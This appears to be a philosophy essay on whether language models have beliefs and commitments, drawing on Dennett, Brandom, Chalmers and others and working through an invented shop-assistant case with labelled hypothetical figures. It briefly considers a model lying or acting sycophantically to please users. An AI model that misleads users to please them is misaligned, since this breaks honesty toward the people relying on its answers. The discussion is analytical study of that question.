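Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to argue against the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. They think this idea accounts well for most of what models write. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy has the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote. They argue that a model's new sentences can get their meaning from human writing in a similar way.

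Names that the model has just made up are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plainly stands for Robespierre. Their argument runs as follows:

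1. A language model can invent a name for something and go on to use it for that thing.
2. The name can't take its reference from the training text, where presumably nobody used it for that thing.
3. Human intentions elsewhere don't supply the reference satisfactorily either.
4. The hypothesis that the model intends the name to stand for that thing explains its answers, including those it would give to further questions, better than accounts without intentions.
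5. If interpretationism is true, a system whose behaviour is well explained in this way has beliefs, desires and intentions.
6. So anyone who gives interpretationism some probability should become more confident that language models have them.

They spend much of the argument on the third premise, where they consider four possible sources of human intention. They argue that the raters who help train a model can't be the source, because models without that training also produce meaningful text. The person who writes the prompt can't be the source either, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same request. They find the reader's understanding the most promising candidate, but a reader can also understand words that the wind has drawn in sand, even though those words mean nothing.

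The remaining source is the developers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that names in a model's output refer because of the intentions behind its design. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended its readings to count as temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the same words referred to Robespierre only when they came from the chatbot. This reply appeals to intuition, and someone persuaded by the thermometer example could accept the odd result.

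Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They hold that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning. This conclusion removes the puzzle about reference, but it also means denying that a reader who works out Marion Starlight's identity has understood a meaningful text.

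The forecaster can ignore that dispute because his prediction depends only on the fourth premise. If GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, he can predict its answer when somebody asks where Marion Starlight was born. A critic might say that the design stance predicts the same answer, since the model continues a text in keeping with what came before. But to know which continuation is in keeping, the critic has to ask what somebody who meant Robespierre would write next, so the prediction still relies on the intention. The name doesn't stand for Robespierre in a new conversation, so any such intention belongs to the instance.

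The evidence is thin. It includes one answer from GPT-4. Lederman and Mahowald also described a second test, in which a model draws a picture from typed characters and names its parts, and expected models to pass it. The sixth premise is also modest. For example, someone might give interpretationism a probability of 0.2. The new names might raise his probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.7 if interpretationism is true, and leave it at 0.1 otherwise. His overall probability that models have beliefs would then rise from 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

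### Shanahan's warning

Shanahan allows the same harmless shorthand for language models as for his watch, as long as everyone remembers that it is shorthand. In his example, Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and a simple question-answering program say Burundi. She may casually say that both of them knew. But Bob can look at a map, argue with somebody who disagrees, and take account of what Alice wants to find out. The program can do none of this, and Shanahan concludes that it has no beliefs "properly speaking".

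Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model only predicts words and therefore can't have beliefs. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected that reading. He distrusts claims about what belief "really" is and prefers to ask when the word is appropriate. The word originally applied, he writes, to creatures that find something out and then change what they do and say. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a chatbot that only handles text can't. In his view, we can gradually be less cautious about using the word as systems gain sight, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and then a body.

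By this standard, it matters whether the shop's assistant can open the returns page. If it can, the tester could change the page to 60 days and ask again. An assistant that then answers 60 days has changed its answer because of something it found out. If it still answers 90 days 70% of the time and 30 days the rest, it has not, and a forecaster who credited it with a belief about the shop's policy would be misled. Shanahan presents his view as one about the use of words, but here it also affects prediction, because the beliefs a system ought to have depend on what it can find out.

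### Belief with a prefix

The philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) offers a way to set aside the question of whether models really believe anything. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes *p*, and he calls this position *quasi-interpretivism*. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes Chalmers's remark that this definition of quasi-belief is exactly the interpretationist definition of belief, except that he stipulates the meaning of a new term instead of claiming to say what belief is. Congdon finds quasi-beliefs useful for talking about language models, and is happy to say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

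The stipulation suits the forecaster well enough, because the forecaster can use quasi-beliefs without waiting for philosophers to agree. Quasi-belief is close to what Dennett offered in 1971, before he claimed that successful prediction was all there was to belief. The risk is that people who began by leaving open whether models have real beliefs will end up saying that models have *only* quasi-beliefs, which would need an argument.

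The prefix "quasi-" does not help if a model's behaviour is too erratic to interpret. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if the model has none in areas where it is inconsistent. The length of the returns period may be one of those areas.

### How stable must behaviour be?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world internally. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. But on an interpretationist view, having beliefs requires more than such representations.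 Beliefs and desires together explain what a system does, so the model must also have stable dispositions to act.

They find the evidence here suggestive but inconclusive. Some of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. GPT-3 tended to make a more generous offer if it had already played the responder, whereas GPT-4's offer didn't change. GPT-3's change may reflect an understanding of the responder's position, but earlier offers in a model's context could also affect its next offer without that understanding.

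In their 2026 version, Goldstein and Levinstein add coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Such an agent is easy to describe as wanting to meet the user's specification and believing that a certain file contains the bug. They see three complications: its goals come from the user, it starts each session without memories, and its training may have left it with a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The patchwork matters most to a forecaster, who has no reliable way to tell which tendency will determine the agent's behavior in a new situation. Goals that come from the user are less of a problem, since employees also get many of their goals from a manager, and knowing the instructions makes them easier to predict. Saving notes between sessions, as some software does, would partly answer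 the point about memory.

They suggest two replies to the charge of instability. One is that every conversation produces a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying answers, in which case the variation would be evidence of lying. They leave open whether either reply works and propose testing whether a model's plans in a game survive changes to the prompts.

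### Which belief fits a 70–30 split?

The goal of pleasing the user can't explain why the assistant gives two different answers to the same question. The tester used the same words in 100 fresh conversations, so the assistant had the same evidence of what she wanted every time. The goal might explain why the assistant drops an answer when asked "are you sure?". If it does, the assistant should drop 30-day answers about as readily as 90-day ones, which a forecaster can test.

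Attributing 70% confidence in a 90-day limit to the assistant, together with the rationality assumption, predicts the wrong pattern of answers. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Chalmers counts credences among the states researchers should look for in AI systems. A rational agent with a credence of 0.70 in a 90-day limit that wants to answer correctly would say 90 days every time, because by its own estimate it would then be right with probability 0.70. If it split its answers 70–30, it would be right with probability 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58.

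The 70% is better explained from the design stance, as a result of the random draw that picks each token. Without that draw, nearly every answer would be 90 days, but it would be strange to say that the assistant had become more confident. The probability of the token "90" isn't a credence about the shop either, because it falls if the model becomes more likely to write "three months", which makes roughly the same claim as "90 days".

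Attributing beliefs works better for predicting what the assistant says after its first answer. In another 100 invented conversations, the assistant again begins by answering 90 days in 70 and 30 days in 30. This time the tester then asks whether she can return a coat she bought 60 days ago. The assistant says yes in 66 of the 70 conversations where it first answered 90 days, and in 3 of the 30 where it first answered 30 days.

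| Attribution | First answer | Correct | Answer about day 60 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the limit is 90 days | Always 90 | 70 | Always yes | 69 |
| The model has a credence of 0.70 in 90 days | Always 90 | 70 | Always yes | 69 |
| Each instance believes the limit it has stated | No prediction | – | Yes after 90, no after 30 | 93 |

On these numbers, the best attribution is a plain belief held by the instance. This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own agent, but only as long as the answers stay consistent. A real assistant might say yes to day 60 equally often whichever limit it had stated, in which case attributing a belief to the instance would not help predict its answers.

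The forecaster does best to combine two stances, counting to get the odds of the first answer and using the belief to predict what follows. A count of the day-60 answers would predict them as well as the belief does, but he would need another count for day 45 and another for a coat with a missing button, whereas the belief already gives him a prediction for day 45.

A credence might still help to predict other things, such as whether the assistant hedges or how easily it gives way, since someone who is 70% sure usually yields sooner than someone who is certain. To test this, the forecaster would have to compare questions on which the assistant seems more and less confident. In a single case, a wavering belief and sycophancy would explain the 40% of dropped answers equally well.

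### What people infer from a model's answers

Most users see a few of a model's answers and guess at the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). They showed people whether one question had been answered correctly and asked whether they expected a correct answer to another. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from standard tests. People generalised consistently enough that a language-processing program could learn to predict their judgements.

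These judgements did not predict well where models would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. In an invented example, a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people give it only easy questions, and it gets 99% of them right. A stronger model impresses them, so they also give it hard questions, and it gets 92% right overall. If each mistake does serious harm, the stronger model does more damage, although it would beat the weaker one on any fixed list of questions.

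People may have generalised in this way because they learned to do it with one another. Someone who can explain a shop's returns policy in detail can almost certainly count 60 days forward from the date on a receipt. The inference is sound for people because their abilities tend to come together, but a language model can have the first ability without the second. Anyone who attributes beliefs relies on similar links, because taking the intentional stance means working out what else a rational agent with this belief would think and do.

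The study is limited as evidence about belief because it tested whether people could predict if an answer would be correct, whereas a forecaster who attributes a false belief is trying to predict a particular wrong answer. For example, Lederman and Mahowald note that if a model claims without any evidence that a certain professor teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will also place her office in Cambridge. The models in the study are also more than two years old, and people have since had far more practice with such systems, so the study doesn't show how well users forecast current models. It does show that people's inferences can be orderly and widely shared but still fail when applied to a machine.

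## Whether either can be reduced to the other

To reduce commitments to predictions, a philosopher would have to restate every claim about an assistant's commitments, without loss, as a claim about what somebody will probably do. To reduce predictions to commitments, the philosopher would have to show that anyone who predicts an assistant by attributing beliefs to it is already making claims about what it ought to say and do.

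### Commitment as a regularity

The simplest way to turn the score into a forecast is to say that a commitment is a regularity in behaviour. An assistant would then be committed to a 90-day limit if it regularly said "90 days", accepted coats on day 60 and so on. Brandom calls such views *regularism*. His argument against them, in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, runs roughly as follows:

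1. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, and these disagree about what comes next.
2. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't settle which regularity is the speaker's rule.
3. If the chosen regularity fits everything the speaker has done, he has made no mistakes.
4. If it doesn't, somebody needs a reason for choosing it over one that does, and the behaviour supplies none.
5. A speaker with a commitment can do what he ought not to do.
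6. So a commitment is not a regularity in the speaker's behaviour.

A number series shows how easily the first premise comes true. Suppose a pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2*n* fits, and gives 10 next. Another rule also fits:

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

The added product is zero in the first four places and 24 in the fifth, so this rule gives 34 next. Multiplying the product by a suitable number can put any number in the fifth place. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose remarks on following rules started this debate, imagined a pupil who adds 2 correctly as far as 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008. The teacher says he has gone wrong, but everything he has written fits the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Brandom calls this the *gerrymandering* problem, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

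The forecaster's clumsy revision after the refusal on day 60 works the same way. It gives the assistant one limit for conversation and another for labels. Under that description, the assistant has behaved perfectly regularly, and the customer has no grounds for complaint.

The forecaster can reply that some regularities are better than others. Dennett's test for a real pattern favours short descriptions, and "add 2" is shorter than "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Even when a long series contains a few slips, "add 2" with a list of the exceptions may be its shortest description. The best description of the data can therefore use a regularity that the speaker has sometimes broken, so the fourth premise is too strong.

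The conclusion still holds, because a departure from the best pattern need not be a fault. When the assistant first answers 30 days, it departs from its usual pattern, but a customer who gets that answer can still hold it to a 30-day limit. If it says 90 an hour later without withdrawing the first answer, she faults it for the 90-day answer, even though that is its usual one.

Writing the rule down doesn't help either. The shop's engineers can put "we accept returns for 90 days" into the assistant's context, but somebody can still apply the sentence wrongly. It doesn't specify, for example, whether the 90 days run from purchase or delivery. A second written rule could settle that, but someone would have to apply that rule correctly too. Brandom concludes that some norms must exist in what people do before anyone states them. So a philosopher who wants a reduction has to go back to behaviour,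 though not necessarily only the speaker's.

### Adding the scorekeepers' behaviour

Brandom's own theory seems to suggest another way to attempt the reduction, because it explains statuses by how people treat one another. *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* (Lauer 2009) divides this explanation into three layers: statuses, the attitudes that create them, and the sanctions that explain those attitudes. A sanction is whatever makes somebody more or less likely to do the same thing again. Brandom considers the last layer possible but optional. If all three hold, a forecast that covered the customers and the manager as well as the assistant would seem to leave nothing out.

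Lauer tests the idea on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Haugeland. A group of early hominids, without language or thought, are born disposed to imitate one another, and to encourage imitation in others while suppressing anything unusual. Such a group will form uniform habits that keep themselves going, and an outsider could reasonably call these habits norms. But the group as a whole can't be wrong about one of these norms, because the norm is whatever they all enforce. That is good enough for a way of greeting people or a folk dance, but not for a claim, since everyone in the shop may agree that a coat is waterproof and be wrong.

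Critics of Brandom have turned this into a dilemma:

1. Brandom explains commitments by the attitudes of the people who keep score.
2. He must describe those attitudes either without normative words or with them.
3. Without normative words, they are more dispositions to respond, and the regularity argument applies to them as it did to the speaker.
4. With normative words, for instance if he says that people *correctly* take the assistant to be committed, he has used the notion that he set out to explain.
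5. So the explanation fails either way.

Brandom chooses the fourth premise. He says that talk of statuses can be replaced only by talk of *proper* attitudes, never by talk of the attitudes people happen to have. The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that this is like defining an authentic Vermeer as a painting that someone has correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't help anyone tell whether a painting is authentic.

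Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, defends Brandom with the example of paper money. A banknote has value because many people are disposed to accept it for goods. Once they are, any one of them can be wrong about its value, just as someone would be wrong to think a new Rolls-Royce is worth $1,000. The note has value because people value it, and its value makes each of them right to do so. Kiesselbach attributes this circularity to the market, not to the explanation.

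Someone who explains the market also takes part in it. If an economist says that a note is worth one loaf, and other traders think it is worth two, they will hurry to buy her notes for a loaf each. She can't refuse them by saying that she was only describing the market. Kiesselbach thinks that talk of meaning works in the same way. In his example, a customer orders water and gets tea from a waiter who uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99% H₂O. When she tells him that "water" in a restaurant means clear water, she shows him how she uses the word and induces him to use it that way with her, which helps to make her claim true.

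The defence answers the charge of circularity reasonably well, but it leaves less room for shared error than Brandom wants. Kiesselbach considers a whole community that starts to count tea as water. He writes that one theorist may say they have all gone wrong and another that they have changed concepts, and that arguing about it is pointless unless the new usage is inconsistent. He also admits that his account no longer explains norms from the outside but describes what people do when they talk about norms, so it doesn't help anyone who hoped to replace the score with a forecast.

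Kiesselbach, like Dennett, imagines a Martian. Kiesselbach's Martian can predict every sentence that people will ever utter about what their words mean. He argues that it still doesn't know the meanings as speakers do, because it takes no part in the practice and nobody grants it any authority over how to talk. A sceptic may answer that this Martian lacks membership, not information, which seems right. But a score can be irreducible without containing any extra information. A pollster who could predict a jury's verdict with certainty would not convict anybody by predicting it. Likewise, when the customer writes down what the assistant has committed itself to, she takes a position that others can dispute, and predicting that she will take it is not the same as taking it. *Week 12 Notes* makes a similar point about anyone who says what a speaker means. Brandom adds there that being right to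 take such a position is only partly like having good evidence for an empirical claim.

Predictions of a model's behavior can still bear on whether to hold it to commitments. Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, thinks there are good reasons, some of them from engineering, to look for purely scientific conditions that are *sufficient* for describing something as having a mind. He argues that we still need normative terms to say what follows from that description. If he is right, a full enough account of an assistant's behavior might one day show that a customer is justified in keeping track of its commitments, but it would not settle what she may demand of it.

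### Does prediction by belief need an "ought"?

The second step of Dennett's procedure asks which beliefs a system *ought* to have, so a forecaster seems to need norms from the start. The case for saying that he can't do without them runs like this:

1. A forecaster who attributes beliefs works out what the system ought to believe and do in its situation.
2. He can't use a record of what it has done instead, because he wants to predict cases that nobody has tried.
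3. The standard he applies is rationality, which people also use to criticise one another's reasoning.
4. So a forecast of this kind depends on a norm.
5. Moreover, a system that mostly violated the standard would have no beliefs to attribute.

The fifth premise is Davidson's and follows from how he thinks interpreters identify beliefs. If somebody says "the limit is 90 days" but doesn't take that to allow a return on day 60, to exclude a 30-day limit or to have anything to do with the calendar, an interpreter has no reason left to say that the belief is about a 90-day limit. One slip doesn't matter, but an interpreter who finds slips everywhere should conclude that he attributed the wrong belief, that he mistranslated the words, or that the speaker has no beliefs.

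Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the step to the fourth premise in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* (1993). They argued that even if people can guess someone's beliefs by asking what he ought to believe, this doesn't show what a belief is. On their view, whether a creature's beliefs are mostly true and consistent is a matter of fact. They also rejected Dennett's suggestion that evolution guarantees that they are, because natural selection favours survival, which true beliefs don't always serve. An animal that wrongly takes ten shadows for a predator, but is right about the eleventh, may outlive a more accurate one.

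Their objection is partly right, because using a norm to predict somebody doesn't amount to holding him to it. The player who predicts a chess computer relies on the standards of good chess, but he need not think that the computer owes anyone a good move. If it blunders, the blunder only counts against his theory of the computer. Similarly, a visitor to a foreign country can predict the traffic by reading a highway code that he thinks absurd.

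The forecaster still has to reason correctly. If he thinks that day 60 falls outside a 90-day limit, he will predict the wrong answer. A meteorologist also has to get her arithmetic right, but she doesn't use her own reasoning as a model of the weather, as the belief forecaster does with the assistant. He assumes that it will draw the conclusions he would draw. This assumption can fail, as it did for the people who guessed which questions a model would answer correctly.

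Brandom has a more ambitious argument, which according to Laurier is that nobody could have non-normative concepts without also understanding normative ones, and that naturalistic philosophers therefore have no reason to be suspicious of norms. Even if the argument is sound, it applies to geologists as much as to people who predict a language model by attributing beliefs to it. It would show that anyone who describes anything must know what it is to use a word correctly, but not that predicting a model involves holding it to commitments.

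The philosopher Bruno Mölder rejects the fifth premise. In *Mind Ascribed* (2010), as Beisecker summarises it, he holds that to believe something is to be "canonically ascribable" as believing it, or roughly, that the accepted standards for attributing beliefs allow the attribution. A subject can meet those standards without behaving mostly rationally, and so can fall short of norms that interpreters rightly apply to him. Mölder counts this as an advantage of his view over Dennett's and Davidson's.

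Beisecker welcomes the result but thinks that Mölder can't explain it while saying so little about norms. One familiar truth about the mind is that people who want something and see how to get it will usually try. Beisecker thinks people enforce such truths on one another as principles, as well as finding that they generally hold. Someone who breaks one may need teaching if they haven't learned it yet, or blame if they are defying it. On this view, an interpreter should look for a capacity to become rational. Beisecker also observes that people often wonder what someone was thinking when that person hasn't done what they expected. Dennett's kind of predictability would then result from training, so an interpreter wouldn't have to assume it at the outset.

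### The premise between "ought" and "will"

Both disputes get easier with Brandom's distinction between two senses of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. In the normative sense, the explanation shows what a person has reason to do. In the predictive sense, it says what the person will do. Applied to the shop's assistant, the two look like this:

1. The assistant has undertaken a commitment to a 90-day limit, and another to print labels for customers who are within the limit.
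2. A coat bought 60 days ago is within the limit.
3. So the assistant ought to print the label.
4. The assistant mostly does what its commitments require.
5. So the assistant will probably print the label.

The normative explanation is complete at line 3. If the assistant then refuses, lines 1 to 3 are still true, and they make the refusal a fault. Line 4, the rationality assumption, is a different type of claim. Working out what follows from a 90-day limit cannot establish it, and evidence about the assistant can refute it.

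In *Week 12 Notes*, Brandom separates three senses of "rational" to avoid blurring this distinction. In the first, a rational being is someone we can properly give reasons to and ask for reasons. In the second, a rational agent reliably does what its reasons recommend, and only this sense makes line 4 true. In the third, used by economists, a rational agent maximises its expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A person who breaks most of his promises is rational in the first sense, since it makes sense to demand an explanation from him, but line 4 would be a poor reason to expect him to repay a loan.

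The distinction also shows why Fodor and Lepore can be right without Brandom being wrong. They hold that line 4 is a factual matter, and he agrees. He would say that they have described how attributions help us predict, and that attributions also have a use that ends at line 3.

### Dennett and Brandom on each other

Brandom takes a good deal from Dennett's intentional stance, which he discusses in the chapter where he attacks regularism. He accepts that a theory of belief should begin with what it is to *treat* something as having beliefs, and that treating it this way involves a view about how it ought to behave. Kiesselbach identifies two changes Brandom makes. Dennett considers one system at a time, as when a player faces a chess computer, while Brandom insists on considering whole groups whose members respond to one another. Brandom also thinks that an attribution can be right or wrong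 in a more substantial sense than Dennett allows.

Brandom's move to groups answers a difficulty in Dennett's picture. For Dennett, the chess computer has beliefs in relation to an opponent who adopts a strategy for predicting it. But adopting a strategy requires beliefs and aims, so the opponent would need an onlooker too, and that onlooker would need another. Brandom answers that people who all treat one another as having commitments need no onlooker. His answer also implies that the computer, which doesn't treat anyone as having commitments, has beliefs only because the player treats it as having them.

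Dennett replied in an essay for a 2010 collection on *Making It Explicit*. He agreed with most of the book and conceded several of Brandom's criticisms of him. He thought that they mainly worked in different directions, and that some friendly amendments on Brandom's side could settle much of the remaining disagreement. Dennett wants to explain by evolution how any creature came to ask another for reasons, whereas Brandom begins with creatures that already do so and wants to say what their practice must be like to count as talking. Replying to Allan Gibbard in the same volume, Brandom maintained that norms arise between people who attribute and acknowledge commitments. But he described this as an experiment, and allowed that a philosopher might instead try to derive norms from good design, as Dennett does, or from biological function, as Ruth Millikan does.

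On this evidence the two men disagree less than their starting points suggest, though an evolutionary explanation wouldn't by itself show that keeping score of someone's commitments is just predicting their behavior. Kiesselbach compares counting with an invented practice, "quounting", which is the same except that people may skip from 28763542 to 28763544. He grants that customs and their natural selection explain why people count and don't quount. But a person who skips a number while counting has still made a mistake, and nobody needs to know the history of arithmetic to point it out. The same is true of an assistant that denies on day 60 what it claimed on day 1, however well an engineer can explain the denial from its training.

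### The pool and the diving platform

Lauer offers a way to accept both kinds of description without ranking them. He distinguishes an observer, who describes a practice from outside, from a participant, who judges moves within it as right or wrong. Suppose an observer describes a community whose members all distinguish what a speaker acknowledges from what he is really committed to. She will report that the members *take* some claims to be objectively correct. Because she finds only their attitudes, she may conclude that the objectivity is an illusion.

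Lauer objects that a visitor from space who watched human conversation in this way would also find only attitudes there, and would be missing something about it. He argues that the observer can't see what the members' claims commit them to until she starts judging for herself whether the claims are correct, and by then she has joined in. He compares the observer's position to a diving platform in the middle of a large pool. From the platform one can see the shape of the pool and the patterns in the crowd, which nobody in the water can see, but one can't swim there. He concludes that people need both positions, that neither replaces the other, and that nobody can occupy both at once.

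The last of these claims seems too strong for the shop example. A teacher who says she expects students to do the reading, but doesn't believe they will, seems to manage both in one sentence. Lauer's observer, though, is more detached than Dennett's forecaster. She sets meaning aside altogether, whereas a forecaster who attributes a belief in a 90-day limit has already understood "90 days" as any customer would. To that extent, he is a participant. A tester who only counts how often the characters "90" appear could remain an outside observer, without knowing what a coat is.

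Participants also have to predict. Lauer explains that, in the practice Brandom describes, each scorekeeper keeps two sets of books on every speaker. One records the commitments as the speaker acknowledges them, and the other records what the scorekeeper thinks those commitments actually involve. Suppose the assistant says that coats have a 90-day return limit and sports clothes a 30-day limit, and the customer has bought a running jacket. She considers it a coat, so in her second book the assistant is committed to accepting the return on day 60. If the assistant classes it as sports clothing, the first book shows no such commitment. She needs the second book to argue her case and the first to guess what the assistant will do when she asks for a return label. She can predict from the first book only with the rationality assumption, because a speaker can fail to act on a commitment that he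 acknowledges.

### When the rationality assumption holds only in places

We can safely assume line 4 for most adults on most everyday matters without thinking about it, but a language model may satisfy it for one kind of task and not for another. Suppose the tester goes back to the 100 conversations in which she asked about a coat bought 60 days ago, and adds two tasks. She asks the model for the last day a customer could return a coat bought on 1 March, which is 30 May under a 90-day limit, and she asks it to print a label for the coat bought 60 days ago. The results, like the rest of the case, are invented.

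| What the 90-day claim requires | Done after answering 90 days | Done after answering 30 days | Share guided by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the 60-day-old coat can come back | 66 of 70 (94%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.94 |
| Give 30 May as the last day | 49 of 70 (70%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0.70 |
| Print the label | 21 of 70 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.13 |

The last column estimates how far line 4 holds for each task. Let *a* be the rate after a 90-day answer and *b* the rate after a 30-day answer, which stands in for how often the assistant would do the thing anyway. If the claim guides the assistant in a share *r* of conversations, and in the rest it behaves as it would have anyway, then *a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so

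*r* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

For the label, that is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.13. This estimate is crude because a 30-day answer may itself discourage the assistant from printing. If it does, 20% understates how often the assistant would print anyway, and the true share is below 0.13.

The customer's page is the same for every row. In any conversation where the assistant has claimed a 90-day limit and not withdrawn it, she can hold it to the answer and the date, and also to the label if it has committed to printing labels for customers within the limit. The forecaster, however, has to treat each row separately. Attributing a belief in a 90-day limit lets him predict the first task very well, the second tolerably, and the third hardly better than if he ignored what the assistant said. A rate of rationality averaged across the rows would mislead him about all three.

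What the assistant believes then depends on the theory. A follower of Dennett can say that the belief explains a real pattern in what the assistant says but very little of what it does with labels, and that no further fact settles whether the assistant "really" believes in the limit. Davidson's interpreter would first look for a more charitable reading, perhaps one on which labels follow a separate rule, and if none fitted, he would be less sure what the assistant meant. On Mölder's view, the attribution can stand despite the bad third row if the accepted standards for attributing beliefs allow it. The customer can complain without choosing among these theories.

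The customer does depend on the first row. *Week 12 Notes* says that taking a normative stance toward another party has no point unless one can interpret that party. Suppose the assistant said "90 days" and then allowed and refused the day-60 return equally often, put the last day anywhere in the year, and agreed when asked that 90 days was shorter than 30. The customer could fault the assistant for one such lapse. But if every answer were like that, she would have no more reason to write "90 days" on her page than anything else, and the forecaster would have to go back to counting how often each answer occurs.

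## How holding people to their word makes them predictable, and whether this works on language models

The rationality assumption usually holds for adults, and several philosophers think this is because people remind, correct and reproach one another until their actions roughly match what they have said. On this view, *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by what they think and want, regulates that behavior as well as describing it.

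### Chess players and hypocrites

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that folk psychology is first of all a skill of shaping one's own thought and conduct to norms that others share. The ability to predict people comes with this skill, just as the ability to predict other players' moves comes with learning chess. She defends this *regulative view* against an account of folk psychology as a kind of amateur science, in which people watch one another, guess at hidden mental causes and predict what will come next.

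A novice learns the rules of chess from a book, but she learns to think as the game requires by playing and having others correct her. She begins to see the threat in a bishop's move that means nothing to a bystander, and her opponents begin to understand her moves too. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that rooks don't move like that, rather than concluding that he follows a different rule and changing her predictions to fit. If he insists, they argue about who has the rule wrong.

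Folk psychology has far more norms. According to McGeer, the core ones concern what to believe given the evidence, what to want given one's needs and dependence on others, and what to do given those beliefs and desires. People who have learned to follow these norms can predict others who have learned them too, but have more trouble with anyone who hasn't. McGeer notes that people understand members of their own culture much better than strangers. She adds that autistic people and most other people find each other's behavior equally puzzling, which would be odd if the only difficulty were one side's inability to detect mental states. She offers this as an observation, without measurements.

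Her best example is hypocrisy. People get angry at a man who praises punctuality and always arrives late. If they only wanted to predict what he does, they would just change how they describe him.

The view also changes what it means to know one's own mind. For McGeer, someone who says "I believe the limit is 90 days" is making up her mind and accepting a standard for her conduct, rather than reporting something she has observed within herself. If she then acts otherwise, the remedy is to change either her conduct or her words so that they match. A single lapse doesn't take away her right to speak for herself, but she loses it if she can't adjust when other people point out the mismatch.

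### Making people easier to read

Tadeusz Zawidzki reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in a 2013 book on what he calls *mindshaping*. Beliefs and desires are hard to read from behavior, because a belief about democracy produces no characteristic movement and many different sets of beliefs and desires can lead to the same act. Zawidzki thinks that people became easier to read as imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and shared stories made members of a group notice the same things and regard the same means as sensible. A simple method of prediction was then good enough. Infants already use one, since they expect hands, boxes and teddy bears to take the efficient route to a goal. According to Huebner's review of *Mindshaping*, the received explanation is instead an arms race, in which some of our ancestors got better at hiding their intentions and others at detecting them.

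Expectations can also shape people in harmful ways. The philosopher Matteo Mameli, who coined the word "mindshaping", observed that adults who expect girls to have certain feelings keep them from boys' toys and games. The girls then have different experiences and may come to fit the expectation. If the adults go on to predict the girls' behaviour correctly, it is partly because their expectations helped to produce it.

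### Commitments first, beliefs later

Bart Geurts gives commitments a still larger role in *Making Sense of Self Talk* (2017), where he treats communication mainly as a way of negotiating commitments. He argues that people need commitments because they cannot coordinate unless they can rely on each other. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, also holds that commitments make behaviour predictable and make people willing to depend on one another. *On Commitments and Other Uncertainty Reduction Tools*, by Michael and Pacherie, likewise treats commitments as a way to reduce uncertainty when people act together.

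Geurts supports his account with the fact that people talk to themselves. If communication were the passing of information, telling oneself something would be pointless, because the speaker already has the information. He gives the example of a mother who tells her son not to touch the toaster. Later the boy feels drawn to it and says "Don't touch the toaster!" to himself, using his mother's rule to guide himself when she isn't there. Geurts also cites an experiment in which adults worked through a column of digits, alternately adding one and subtracting one. When the plus and minus signs were missing, reciting the days of the week or the months slowed them by 60%, probably because it blocked the silent speech they used to keep track of whether to add or subtract next.

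In a talk abstract, Geurts (2019) suggests that belief talk grew out of this practice, since people who could already talk about what others had said were not far from talking about what others believed. That would help with a puzzle Rakoczy and Behne raise in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* If conversation requires elaborate reasoning about other people's thoughts, it is hard to explain how small children, who seem bad at such reasoning, ever start to talk. Belief talk may have developed in the order Geurts proposes, but the abstract doesn't show that it did.

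### When people start saying "she believes"

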